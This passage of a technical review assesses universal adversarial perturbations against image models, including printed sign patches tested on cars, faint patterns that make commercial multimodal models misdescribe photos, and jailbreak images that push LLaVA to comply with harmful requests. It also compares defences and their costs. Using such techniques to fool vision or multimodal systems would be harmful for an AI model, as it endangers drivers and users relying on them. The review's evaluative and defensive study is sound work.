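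They suggest that a company running its own model check a random sample of predictions, which puts an upper limit on p. If reviewers checked 3,000 predictions and found no attacks, the company could be 95% confident that attacks made up less than about 0.1% of the total. The developer of a freely downloadable encoder cannot run this check, because the images go to other companies' products.

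## Tests on cameras, vehicles and commercial systems

The last premise of the 2018 claim is that changed outputs do harm. Researchers have come closest to testing this by photographing printed patterns, driving past them, and sending altered images to commercial services. Most of the tests with cameras and cars use visible patches or posters. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount but covers only one object, whereas a universal perturbation changes the whole image slightly. These tests therefore provide only indirect evidence about universal perturbations, mainly by measuring how distance, cameras and the rest of a product affect an attack.

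### Printed patterns and moving cameras

Mopuri and colleagues cited *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) for attacks outside the laboratory. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed each print once with a phone from a short distance, and gave the photographs to the classifier Inception v3. It still misclassified "a significant fraction" of them.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector that finds and labels the objects in a scene, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They deliberately used large budgets, up to 51 for one attack, compared with 10 for GD-UAP. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with the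 strongest attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% and 27% respectively, so the attack had almost no effect.

Lu and colleagues also attached altered signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the signs. In one drive, it classified the sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still recognise the sign.

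One attack that Lu and colleagues tested, on a separate sign classifier, was an exception and grew stronger with distance. At 0.5 metres, the classifier recognised 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it recognised 7% and 30%. Lu and colleagues think this happened because the pattern was coarser, so the camera could still resolve it from farther away. If so, distance protects better against fine patterns than against coarse ones.

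Lu, Sibai and colleagues asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact". Several answers came within months. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe how Athalye and colleagues optimised a pattern over a range of simulated views instead of a single one. The resulting 3D-printed objects fooled a classifier from many angles and distances. Brown and colleagues made a conspicuous printed patch, rather than a faint pattern, and intended it to work in any scene, which makes it universal in the same sense as a UAP.

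Akhtar and Mian's survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), also describes altered road signs that fooled classifiers at high rates in drive-by tests. Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four people who had said there was no need to worry about adversarial examples, changed their position before the end of 2017. Their paper that year, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, describes physical objects that fooled YOLO and a second standard detector, although this took large perturbations.

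All these successful attacks used visible patterns. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) tested faint perturbations in Kurakin's set-up, at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Printing destroyed ordinary perturbations, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. Perturbations computed to account for the printer and camera survived and in many cases lowered accuracy to zero, but they worked poorly when added digitally. Faint patterns made for a camera may therefore fail as digital input, and published digital patterns may fail through a camera.

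### Altering the camera

An attacker who wants to alter every image has to work at the camera, because nobody can print a faint pattern over a whole street. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, placed a mostly translucent sticker over a camera lens. The sticker added the same inconspicuous perturbation to every image the camera took, which made a classifier mislabel objects of one chosen class as another chosen class. This is the closest physical counterpart to a universal perturbation.

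A sticker on the lens only partly resembles a digital universal perturbation. The camera focuses on the scene, so anything on the lens appears blurred, and a sticker can't reproduce the fine detail of a digital pattern. The attack also targeted one type of object, so its success is not comparable with a fooling rate over all images. Covering the lens would be simpler, so the sticker is useful only where a blocked camera would raise an alarm but a slightly dirty one would not.

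Differences between cameras may also hinder attacks. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of a decade of such work, describes an attack designed to fool a classifier behind one type of image signal processor, the component that turns sensor readings into a picture. The attack left other processors unaffected. Its designers wanted it to be selective, so the result doesn't show that attacks usually fail when the camera changes. Still, products that share an encoder may respond differently to the same physical pattern because their cameras process it differently.

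### From a missed sign to a missed stop

An attack succeeds at model level if the model's output is wrong, and at system level if the whole product then behaves wrongly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured both for stop signs with printed patches meant to make a detector miss them. They filmed each sign outdoors from 45 metres down to 4 and recorded how often the detector missed it in each of nine distance ranges. They then ran a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control software, and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output at the rate measured for each range.

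The detectors missed the sign about 45% of the time on average across the five attacks. The simulated car still stopped in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. Each time, the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, had registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance, which is about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour. One patch had an average success rate of 53%, but the detector found the sign in 90.4% of frames at distances between 15 and 20 metres.

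Part of the model-level success did not come from the patches. The highest of the five rates, 71.2%, is for a patch tested on YOLOv2, an older detector that could not find even a clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. The average counts the five distance ranges beyond 20 metres as successes for the attack. Scored the same way, the clean sign has a "success rate" of 66.4%, so the patch added only about five points. Like a fooling rate reported without a random-noise baseline, the 71.2% figure greatly overstates the attack's strength.

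Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned three of the attacks to focus on distances at which the car still has time to stop. Violations rose from zero to about 70% on average, and to 100% in three of the six combinations of attack and speed. For one attack, the model-level rate rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%, but violations at 35 miles per hour rose from none of the runs to all of them. A model-level average is a poor guide to system-level success because it weights all distances equally, including those that have little effect on whether the car stops.

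The original result of zero also depended on the car's settings and the kind of object. Under gentler braking, the older version of that attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and in 50% with another. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt led to simulated collisions in about 47% of runs before redesign and 82% afterwards. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) had already found that tracking makes attacks on driving systems harder but does not stop carefully made ones.

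The simulation may also have understated the risk to the car, because it deletes detections independently. A tracker usually drops an object only after several misses in a row. If that takes six misses, and the detector misses the sign in 40% of frames, the chance that six given frames are all misses is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%, when misses are independent. In a real drive, neighbouring frames look alike and misses tend to come in runs, so the tracker would lose the sign more often.

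### Tests on commercial cars

Manufacturers don't publish their detectors, so attacks on their cars depend on transfer from other models. In a 2019 test, Morgulis and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different limit. The changes were in shades of grey and could pass for wear or sun damage. The team showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television screen, photographed them from many angles and tested the photographs on a classifier they had not used to make the signs. They kept about 100 that fooled it in more than 90% of usable views, and printed a smaller selection at full size.

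Morgulis and colleagues tested printed adversarial signs on a test track, using only one car. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's sign-recognition system, and they did so on almost every lap at speeds between 30 and 70 kilometres per hour. That is a high rate for a system whose design the attackers did not know, but these signs had already passed a strict screening. Before adding the screening step, the researchers had expected fewer than 5% to transfer.

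A broader test gave a much lower rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial vehicle models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, for a total of five functions. For each function, they tried three published attacks that use printed patches to hide a sign from detection, and made each patch with two different surrogate detectors, giving 30 combinations. They drove past every sign three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

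Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the three original papers. The published rates did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the attack with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

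The 6.67% is the chance that a randomly chosen patch works on a randomly chosen function. An attacker who knows the car can try several patches first, so the share of vulnerable functions, which was one in five, also matters. Such an attacker would do better than the 6.67% average.

The two vehicle studies also defined success differently. Wang, Xie and colleagues counted a sign that the car ignored as a success for the attacker, while Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a failure because ignoring a doctored sign is a reasonable response. Their attack succeeded only if the car displayed the wrong limit or its sign recognition froze for about a minute. The 40% and 6.67% figures therefore describe different attacks as well as different cars.

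The 2025 test has some limitations. The cars drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park in sunshine. None of the three attacks had public code, so the team had to rebuild them. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of only four, so "at least" is too strong. They also measured whether a symbol was missing from a display, and a driver who sees the real sign can still stop.

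### Hiding a sign and faking one

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the detection until they had passed the sign's position, however long that took, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

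Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. To hide a sign, the attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. To fake one, it needs to succeed only once. If there are m such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability x independently of the others, then

P(hiding succeeds) = xᵐ

P(faking succeeds) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

The cars could store a sign that was visible for only one second. A driver approaching a sign normally has it in view for at least two to five seconds, which gives the car at least two to five chances to store it. If a quarter of a second is enough, five seconds give it 20 chances.

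| Detection moments | Hiding, with 90% success at each | Faking, with 10% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

An attack that nearly always works on a single frame will usually fail to hide a sign over 20 moments, because it has to work at every one. Faking a sign takes only one success in those 20 moments, so even an attack that nearly always fails on a single frame will usually manage it.

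Wang, Xie and colleagues applied these formulas to per-frame success rates they had measured at distances of up to 30 metres. The next table gives the results, in per cent, for hiding a stop sign. The transfer columns are averages over six research detectors that the attacker had not used.

| Attack | White-box, per frame | White-box, with memory | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
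| RP₂ | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

Faking attacks were far more successful than hiding attacks. One, from the work that introduced SIB, makes a detector see a stop sign where there is none. With memory included, its calculated success rate was 87.6% in the white-box case and 64.2% on transfer. Improving an attack's success against the model can also matter little once memory is included. One refinement raised the per-frame success rate of another faking attack by 22 percentage points, but with memory the rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%. These are calculations on research detectors, because the tests on the four cars covered only hiding.

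Memory only partly explains the results on the cars. All six stop-sign patches failed on the one car without memory, and the only car they fooled had it. Some of the patches' failures must come from differences between the manufacturers' detectors and the public surrogates, but the experiments cannot separate the two causes.

The formulas also hold only if the moments are independent, and with a fixed pattern they probably aren't. The pattern, the camera and the light stay much the same throughout an approach, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. This dependence makes a sign easier to hide and harder to fake. If all the moments succeed or fail together, hiding works in 90% of approaches and faking in 10%, however many moments there are. If half of all approaches are like this and the other half follow the formulas with 20 moments, hiding works in 51% and faking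 in 49%.

Repeated drives gave very similar results. All three runs agreed in each of the 30 combinations, and the signs in the 2019 test gave the same result on almost every lap. Within a single approach to a sign, however, the attack's success changed with distance. The RP₂ patch hid the sign in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres, where the detector could hardly detect a clean sign either, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Wang, Xie and colleagues allow for this by using a separate rate for each distance range, but they still treat the moments within a range as independent.

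A universal pattern on the lens or in the camera's software would probably make errors in successive frames more dependent on each other than a patch would, because the pattern keeps its size and position in the image while a patch grows as the car approaches. If successive frames all received the same dominant label, the majority vote that Lu, Sibai and colleagues proposed would confirm the error instead of correcting it, and a car with a memory might store it. None of these vehicle studies tested such a pattern, so this is an inference from the experiments on single images.

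### Closed commercial image models

Services that answer questions about pictures are easier to reach than cars, because users upload the pixels themselves. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, tested faint universal patterns on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose weights are secret. They made one pattern for each of 100 target pictures, meant to make a model describe any photograph as if it were the target. They made the patterns using 20 photographs, with several public image encoders as surrogates, and then added them to 30 other photographs. The perturbation budget was 16/255, larger than X-Transfer's 12/255.

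To score an attempt, they had the commercial model caption both the altered photograph and the target picture. A language model then rated how similar the two captions were, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success. They also counted how many of three keywords for the target appeared in the caption. The table gives the results as percentages of unseen photographs.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
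|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 15.9 |
| At least one keyword | 52.0 | 52.6 | 14.5 |
| At least two keywords | 34.5 | 34.8 | 8.7 |
| All three keywords | 9.9 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The threshold of 0.3 is lenient. On GPT-4o, fewer than one caption in ten contained all three keywords, so the pattern usually conveyed only part of the target picture. But chance resemblance can't explain much of the result. Perturbations made for single photographs reached 93.0% on GPT-4o for those photographs, but only 3.3% when Lu and colleagues added them to others. An older universal method, adapted to the same task, reached 38.0%.

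The attack succeeded much more often when the pattern was made from more photographs. Its success rate on GPT-4o was 9.0% with two photographs, 27.0% with five, 42.3% with ten and 61.7% with 20. An attacker can easily find 20 photographs, so this requirement offers no protection.

These results are more direct evidence about deployed models than anything in the 2018 paper. The pattern was faint and universal, the attackers did not have the target's weights, and the altered photographs went through the services' own processing. For products that accept uploads, the test supports the premises that deployed models share the weakness and that an attacker can get a pattern into their input. The much lower rate on Claude shows that the weakness varies widely between products. OpenAI and Google have released several models since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, so the rates may not hold for their current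 models.

The measured outcome is still a wrong description, which shows only that the attack works on the model. Whether it does harm depends on who uses the description and for what. A person who can see the photograph would notice the error, but an automatic filter or a shopping program that acts on the caption might not. Lu, Yu and colleagues did not connect the models to such a product. The pathology experiments did not test a full system either, because the universal pattern went directly into the encoders, without a scanner, a hospital archive or a pathologist in between.

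## Defences and what they cost

Most of the attacks described so far targeted undefended models. A useful defence has to lower the attacker's success rate without losing much accuracy on ordinary images, and keep working when the attacker knows about it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker recomputes the perturbation with the defence in place. Tests that use precomputed perturbations instead usually overstate how well a defence works.

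In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the most obvious defence, training the network on perturbed images. They computed ten universal patterns for VGG-F and trained it for five more passes through its training images, adding one of the patterns to about half of them. A new pattern computed for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, and the error on ordinary images rose slightly. A second round, with ten patterns made for the retrained network, gave a fooling rate of 80.0%, and more rounds never got it below 76.2%. The network had probably learned to resist only patterns similar to those in its training.

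### Cleaning the image first

Other defences leave the network unchanged and process the image first. Mopuri and colleagues tested 11 defences without retraining GoogLeNet. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bilateral smoothing averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, which removes faint texture but keeps edges. Akhtar, Liu and Mian trained a separate network, called the rectifying network, to remove universal perturbations. The table gives GoogLeNet's accuracy on clean images and the fooling rates of three patterns, in per cent.

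| Defence | Clean accuracy | GD-UAP, range prior | GD-UAP, training images | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74 | 71.44 | 83.54 | 78.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.50 | 51.22 | 61.38 | 42.62 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.16 | 41.84 | 44.62 | 31.40 |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.28 | 21.50 | 22.34 | 22.74 |
| Rectifying network | 68.90 | 46.60 | 52.50 | 21.35 |

Mopuri and colleagues write that the patterns still change more than 45% of labels under most of the defences. This is true of the range-prior pattern, under six of the 11 defences, but not of the others. They also consider the loss of accuracy from the strongest defences unacceptable. Across their six networks, bilateral smoothing lowered the range-prior fooling rate to 21–36% and reduced each network's clean accuracy by 10–18%.

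Whether such a price is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Let L be the accuracy a defence loses on ordinary images and G the accuracy it gains on attacked ones. If all errors cost the same, the defence pays for itself once attacks make up more than

L / (L + G)

of all inputs. This extends the calculation by Raff and colleagues, who assumed that a robust model stops every attack. If the whole fall in the range-prior fooling rate counts as accuracy gained, which flatters the defences, the threshold is about 16% of inputs for bilateral smoothing, 10% for JPEG at quality 75 and 3% for the rectifying network.

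The rectifying network adds little burden, but its protection is narrow. Its designers trained it on patterns from the 2017 method, and it cut the fooling rate of such patterns by nearly three quarters. GD-UAP patterns made with training images still had a fooling rate of 52.50%. An attacker could get past the defence by using a different method, even without knowing the network was there.

None of these patterns was designed to defeat the defence, so the table shows the most protection it is likely to give. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, note that attackers who know about an input-cleaning network can easily defeat it, at least with perturbations made for single images.

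Mopuri and colleagues' test of a more stable architecture has the same weakness. The early layers of this hybrid network use a fixed calculation, the scattering transform, which never enlarges the difference between two images. Range-prior patterns made on VGG-13 changed 31% of the hybrid's labels, compared with 39% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Patterns made on ResNet-18 changed 28% of the hybrid's labels, compared with 45% for VGG-13. These were all transfer attacks, because the gradient of the scattering transform is hard to compute. An attacker who could compute it might do much better.

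### Training against a pattern that keeps changing

Shafahi and colleagues instead let the pattern change while the network learns. They look for the weights w that solve

min over w of max over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ loss(w, xᵢ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the best single pattern an attacker could find for the current weights, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to classify well despite it. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate worst-case perturbation for each image, which takes several PGD steps per image throughout training. Universal adversarial training keeps one δ throughout. For each batch, it updates the weights once, moves δ once in the direction that raises the loss, and clips δ. The next batch starts from that δ, so the search for a strong pattern continues across batches and needs no inner loop.

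Training a model against a single universal perturbation, δ, takes twice as much computation as normal training. Training against a separate perturbation for each image, computed with seven PGD steps, took about four times as much computation as the universal method. A faster variant of the universal method uses the same gradient calculation to update both the weights and δ, which adds almost no computation to normal training.

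Training against universal perturbations also requires less robustness from the network than training against per-image ones. Suppose pattern 1 causes a loss of 4 on image A and 0 on image B, while pattern 2 does the reverse. An attacker who can choose a pattern for each image causes an average loss of 4, but one who must use the same pattern on both causes only 2. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) make this argument in general form in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*. Per-image training protects against universal patterns, but it prepares the network for a stronger attack than is possible with any single pattern, and accuracy on unperturbed images falls considerably. Their method lies between the two, with each perturbation shared by a small group of images. According to *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey*, it helped segmentation models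 as well as classifiers.

Shafahi and colleagues computed a new pattern for each hardened network from its own weights, so their test was adaptive. The table gives accuracy in per cent, at a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Clean images | With a new universal pattern |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, per-image PGD | 87.25 | 86.1 |
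| CIFAR-10, universal | 93.5 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet (AlexNet), ordinary | 56.4 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet (AlexNet), universal | 49.5 | 42.0 |
| ImageNet (AlexNet), low-cost universal | 48.4 | 28.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy the defence gains on attacked inputs would offset what it loses on clean ones if attacks made up 2% of inputs. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 15%, because AlexNet lost seven points of clean accuracy. These results are much better than those of 2017, and the obvious reason is that the network never had a fixed set of patterns to memorise.

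The defence protects mainly against universal perturbations. A hardened network classified only 17.21% of images correctly when the attacker computed a separate perturbation for each one. The method also needs labelled data and trains one network for one task, so a company with ten products would have to repeat it ten times.

### Repairing the shared encoder

If the products use the same encoder, the company could repair that instead. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this for the CLIP image encoder that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use. Their method, FARE, trains the encoder a little further with the loss

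Loss(x) = max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂², subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, and z is an altered copy of the image x. The training pulls the new encoder's features for the worst altered copy towards the original encoder's features for the clean image. It uses no labels, text or task head. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, and they took about 0.2% of the computation used in CLIP's original training.

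One repair could protect many tasks because of the loss used to train it. The closer an altered image's features are to those of the clean original, the less any linear head's score can change, so the repair helps all such heads at once without retraining them. However, training on ImageNet may not keep the features close for very different images.

TeCoA, an earlier method, trains the encoder to give altered ImageNet pictures their correct labels. This can distort the features of images outside ImageNet's categories. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) likewise describes TeCoA as prone to over-fitting. TeCoA also preserves only the direction of the features, but the language models in products such as LLaVA also use their length.

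The next table compares the encoders. The number after each method is the budget used in training, in units of 1/255. "Attacked" refers to attacks with a budget of 4/255. The classification figures are average accuracies over 13 datasets that the repair did not use, and the other figures are averages of two captioning and two question-answering scores.

| Encoder | Classification: clean | Attacked | LLaVA: clean | Attacked | OpenFlamingo: clean | Attacked |
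|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| FARE, 2 | 67.0 | 20.5 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE, 4 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

These tests were demanding because the attacker knew the repaired weights and computed a new perturbation for each image. Both products benefited from the repair without any retraining of their language models. The protection was far from complete, since even with the strongest encoder, LLaVA kept only about a third of its original score under attack.

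FARE did better against attackers who tried to make the model output a particular sentence. With the original encoder, Schlarmann and colleagues made LLaVA produce each of six chosen texts on all 25 images they tried. With the encoder trained at 4/255, all 150 attempts at the same budget failed, even with 10,000 optimisation steps per image. An attack with 500 steps was much less successful, so a quick test would have exaggerated the protection.

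### Does every task benefit?

Results vary widely around these averages. Under attack at 4/255, the encoder trained at that budget correctly classified 74.4% of images from STL10, which has ten broad classes, but only 12.7% of images by car model and 2.6% by aircraft type. That training also reduced its accuracy on clean satellite images from 62.6% to 18.3%. The defence seems to help least, and reduce clean accuracy most, on tasks that involve fine distinctions or unfamiliar kinds of image.

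One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, also makes the repair look better than it is. The task is to decide whether a tissue image contains a tumour, and random guesses are right about half the time. The encoder scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which suggests that its answers were no better than chance in both cases. Without PCAM, FARE's small lead over TeCoA under attack disappears, and both average about 31%.

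These tests did not cover segmentation or depth estimation, so the benefit remains a prediction for two of the three tasks in the 2018 claim. They also did not include universal patterns. An attacker who tailors perturbations to each image could use any universal pattern within the same budget, so a model that resists the best per-image attack at 4/255 must also resist universal patterns of that size. But most universal patterns are larger. X-Transfer uses 12/255, three times the largest budget in FARE's training, and the results in the table don't guarantee protection at that size.

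The closest evidence for larger budgets comes from tests of jailbreak images, which lead a model to comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 15 using FARE's, compared with 13 without an attack. At 64/255, it complied with 36 using the original encoder and 23 using FARE's. FARE therefore gives some protection beyond its training budget, although Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

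Later work has mostly confirmed the approach without closing this gap:

- *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that FARE also works on two larger CLIP encoders, at a budget of 2/255. A robust image encoder did nothing against altered text, however, and only models with robust encoders for both images and text resisted both kinds of attack. This matters for attacks such as C-PGC, which change a word as well as the picture.
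- *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average gain in robustness of 6.4% over FARE, at a budget of only 1/255 and against ordinary PGD with 20 steps. In the multi-task experiments by Ghamizi and colleagues, a stronger attack erased some gains that ordinary PGD had shown.
- *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that repairing CLIP on a classification dataset is itself part of the problem. It differs so much from the original training that the encoder loses ability and its robustness transfers poorly.

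### A defence for companies that did not make the encoder

A company that builds on a public encoder may not want to wait for its developer. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, published a method for this case, ZePAD, in February. ZePAD combines three encoders. Two are public ones that the company trains further on adversarial images, and it trains the third itself on clean images only. Each has its own head. If m is the highest probability that a head gives to any label, its answer receives a weight proportional to

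c = m × e^{3(m − 0.5)}

If m is 0.9 for one head and 0.5 for the other two, the confident head gets about 75% of the weight. The clean encoder is expected to be most confident on ordinary images, and the other two on attacked ones. The formula matters little in practice. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 77.7% with the weights and 75.8% with plain averaging.

Lei and colleagues tested 11 small self-supervised encoders against AdvEncoder at a budget of 10/255. AdvEncoder is the other downstream-agnostic attack that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack, averaged over the 11 encoders. For the last column, the company tuned the encoders once, on CIFAR-10, then trained only the heads for each new dataset.

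| Dataset | One undefended encoder | ZePAD tuned on that dataset | ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 82.6 / 52.0 | 82.5 / 73.1 | 84.9 / 73.2 |
| Animals | 88.5 / 54.2 | 98.1 / 88.5 | 92.1 / 73.9 |
| Traffic signs | 79.2 / 17.2 | 94.5 / 74.9 | 83.3 / 55.0 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.1 / 33.2 | 73.4 / 62.5 | 65.3 / 51.3 |
| House numbers | 66.4 / 13.1 | 94.6 / 87.0 | 77.1 / 59.5 |

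Tuning once gave about two thirds of the robustness gain from tuning separately for each dataset. Both versions usually raised clean accuracy too, hence "zero-sacrifice" in the title. The comparison favours ZePAD, because it has three encoders and trains them on more data, while the undefended system has one frozen encoder.

In a test on one encoder and the animal pictures, Lei and colleagues separated the effect of adding encoders from that of adversarial training. Using three encoders without adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8% and accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%. Adversarial training then raised accuracy under attack to 74.7%. More than half of the gain in robustness therefore came from adding encoders that the attacker had not targeted.

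An adaptive attacker would target the defence's encoders and heads. In what Lei and colleagues call a white-box test, the attacker knew both public encoders, and average accuracy under attack still ranged from 52% to 89% across six datasets. But they report no attack computed against all three encoders and heads together. Chen and colleagues successfully attacked two different driving models at once, which gives reason to doubt that the defence would withstand such an attack, although they attacked one image at a time.

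With ZePAD, processing also took about 30% longer and used more than twice the memory (157 megabytes instead of 67). These increases are trivial for encoders of this size but might not be for the large ones in commercial products. Lei and colleagues found that ZePAD also helped with retrieval, but they did not test detection or segmentation, whose networks often use several encoder layers at once.

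### Later fine-tuning and old encoders

Repairing a shared encoder helps only if the repair survives any later fine-tuning by product developers. Neither Schlarmann and colleagues nor Lei and colleagues tested this, because both kept the repaired encoders frozen. Fine-tuning for accuracy alone does nothing to preserve robustness, and if Ilyas and colleagues are right about fragile features, it favours relearning them. I expect light adaptation such as LoRA to preserve more of the repair than full fine-tuning, since it preserved more of the original weakness. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after the product's own training has finished. That avoids the problem, but every company that fine-tunes would have to apply the repair separately.

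Products that use a frozen encoder are easier to defend, because developers can replace the old encoder with the repaired one. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with images altered to fool OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP. These images lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 when it used the same original encoder, but with FARE's encoders LLaVA scored between 109 and 116, about the same as on clean images. Replacing the encoder therefore stops patterns already in circulation from working, but attackers can download the repaired encoder and start again.

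Product makers still have to switch to the robust encoder, which lowers everyday performance. Schlarmann and colleagues say that most users will not give up ordinary performance for robustness. With FARE trained at 2/255, classification accuracy falls by 6.1 points on clean images and rises by 20.5 on images attacked at 4/255, so attacks would have to make up 23% of inputs before the gains outweighed the losses. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to 0.3%. A bank might accept that exchange, but the maker of a photo-captioning app would probably keep the old encoder.
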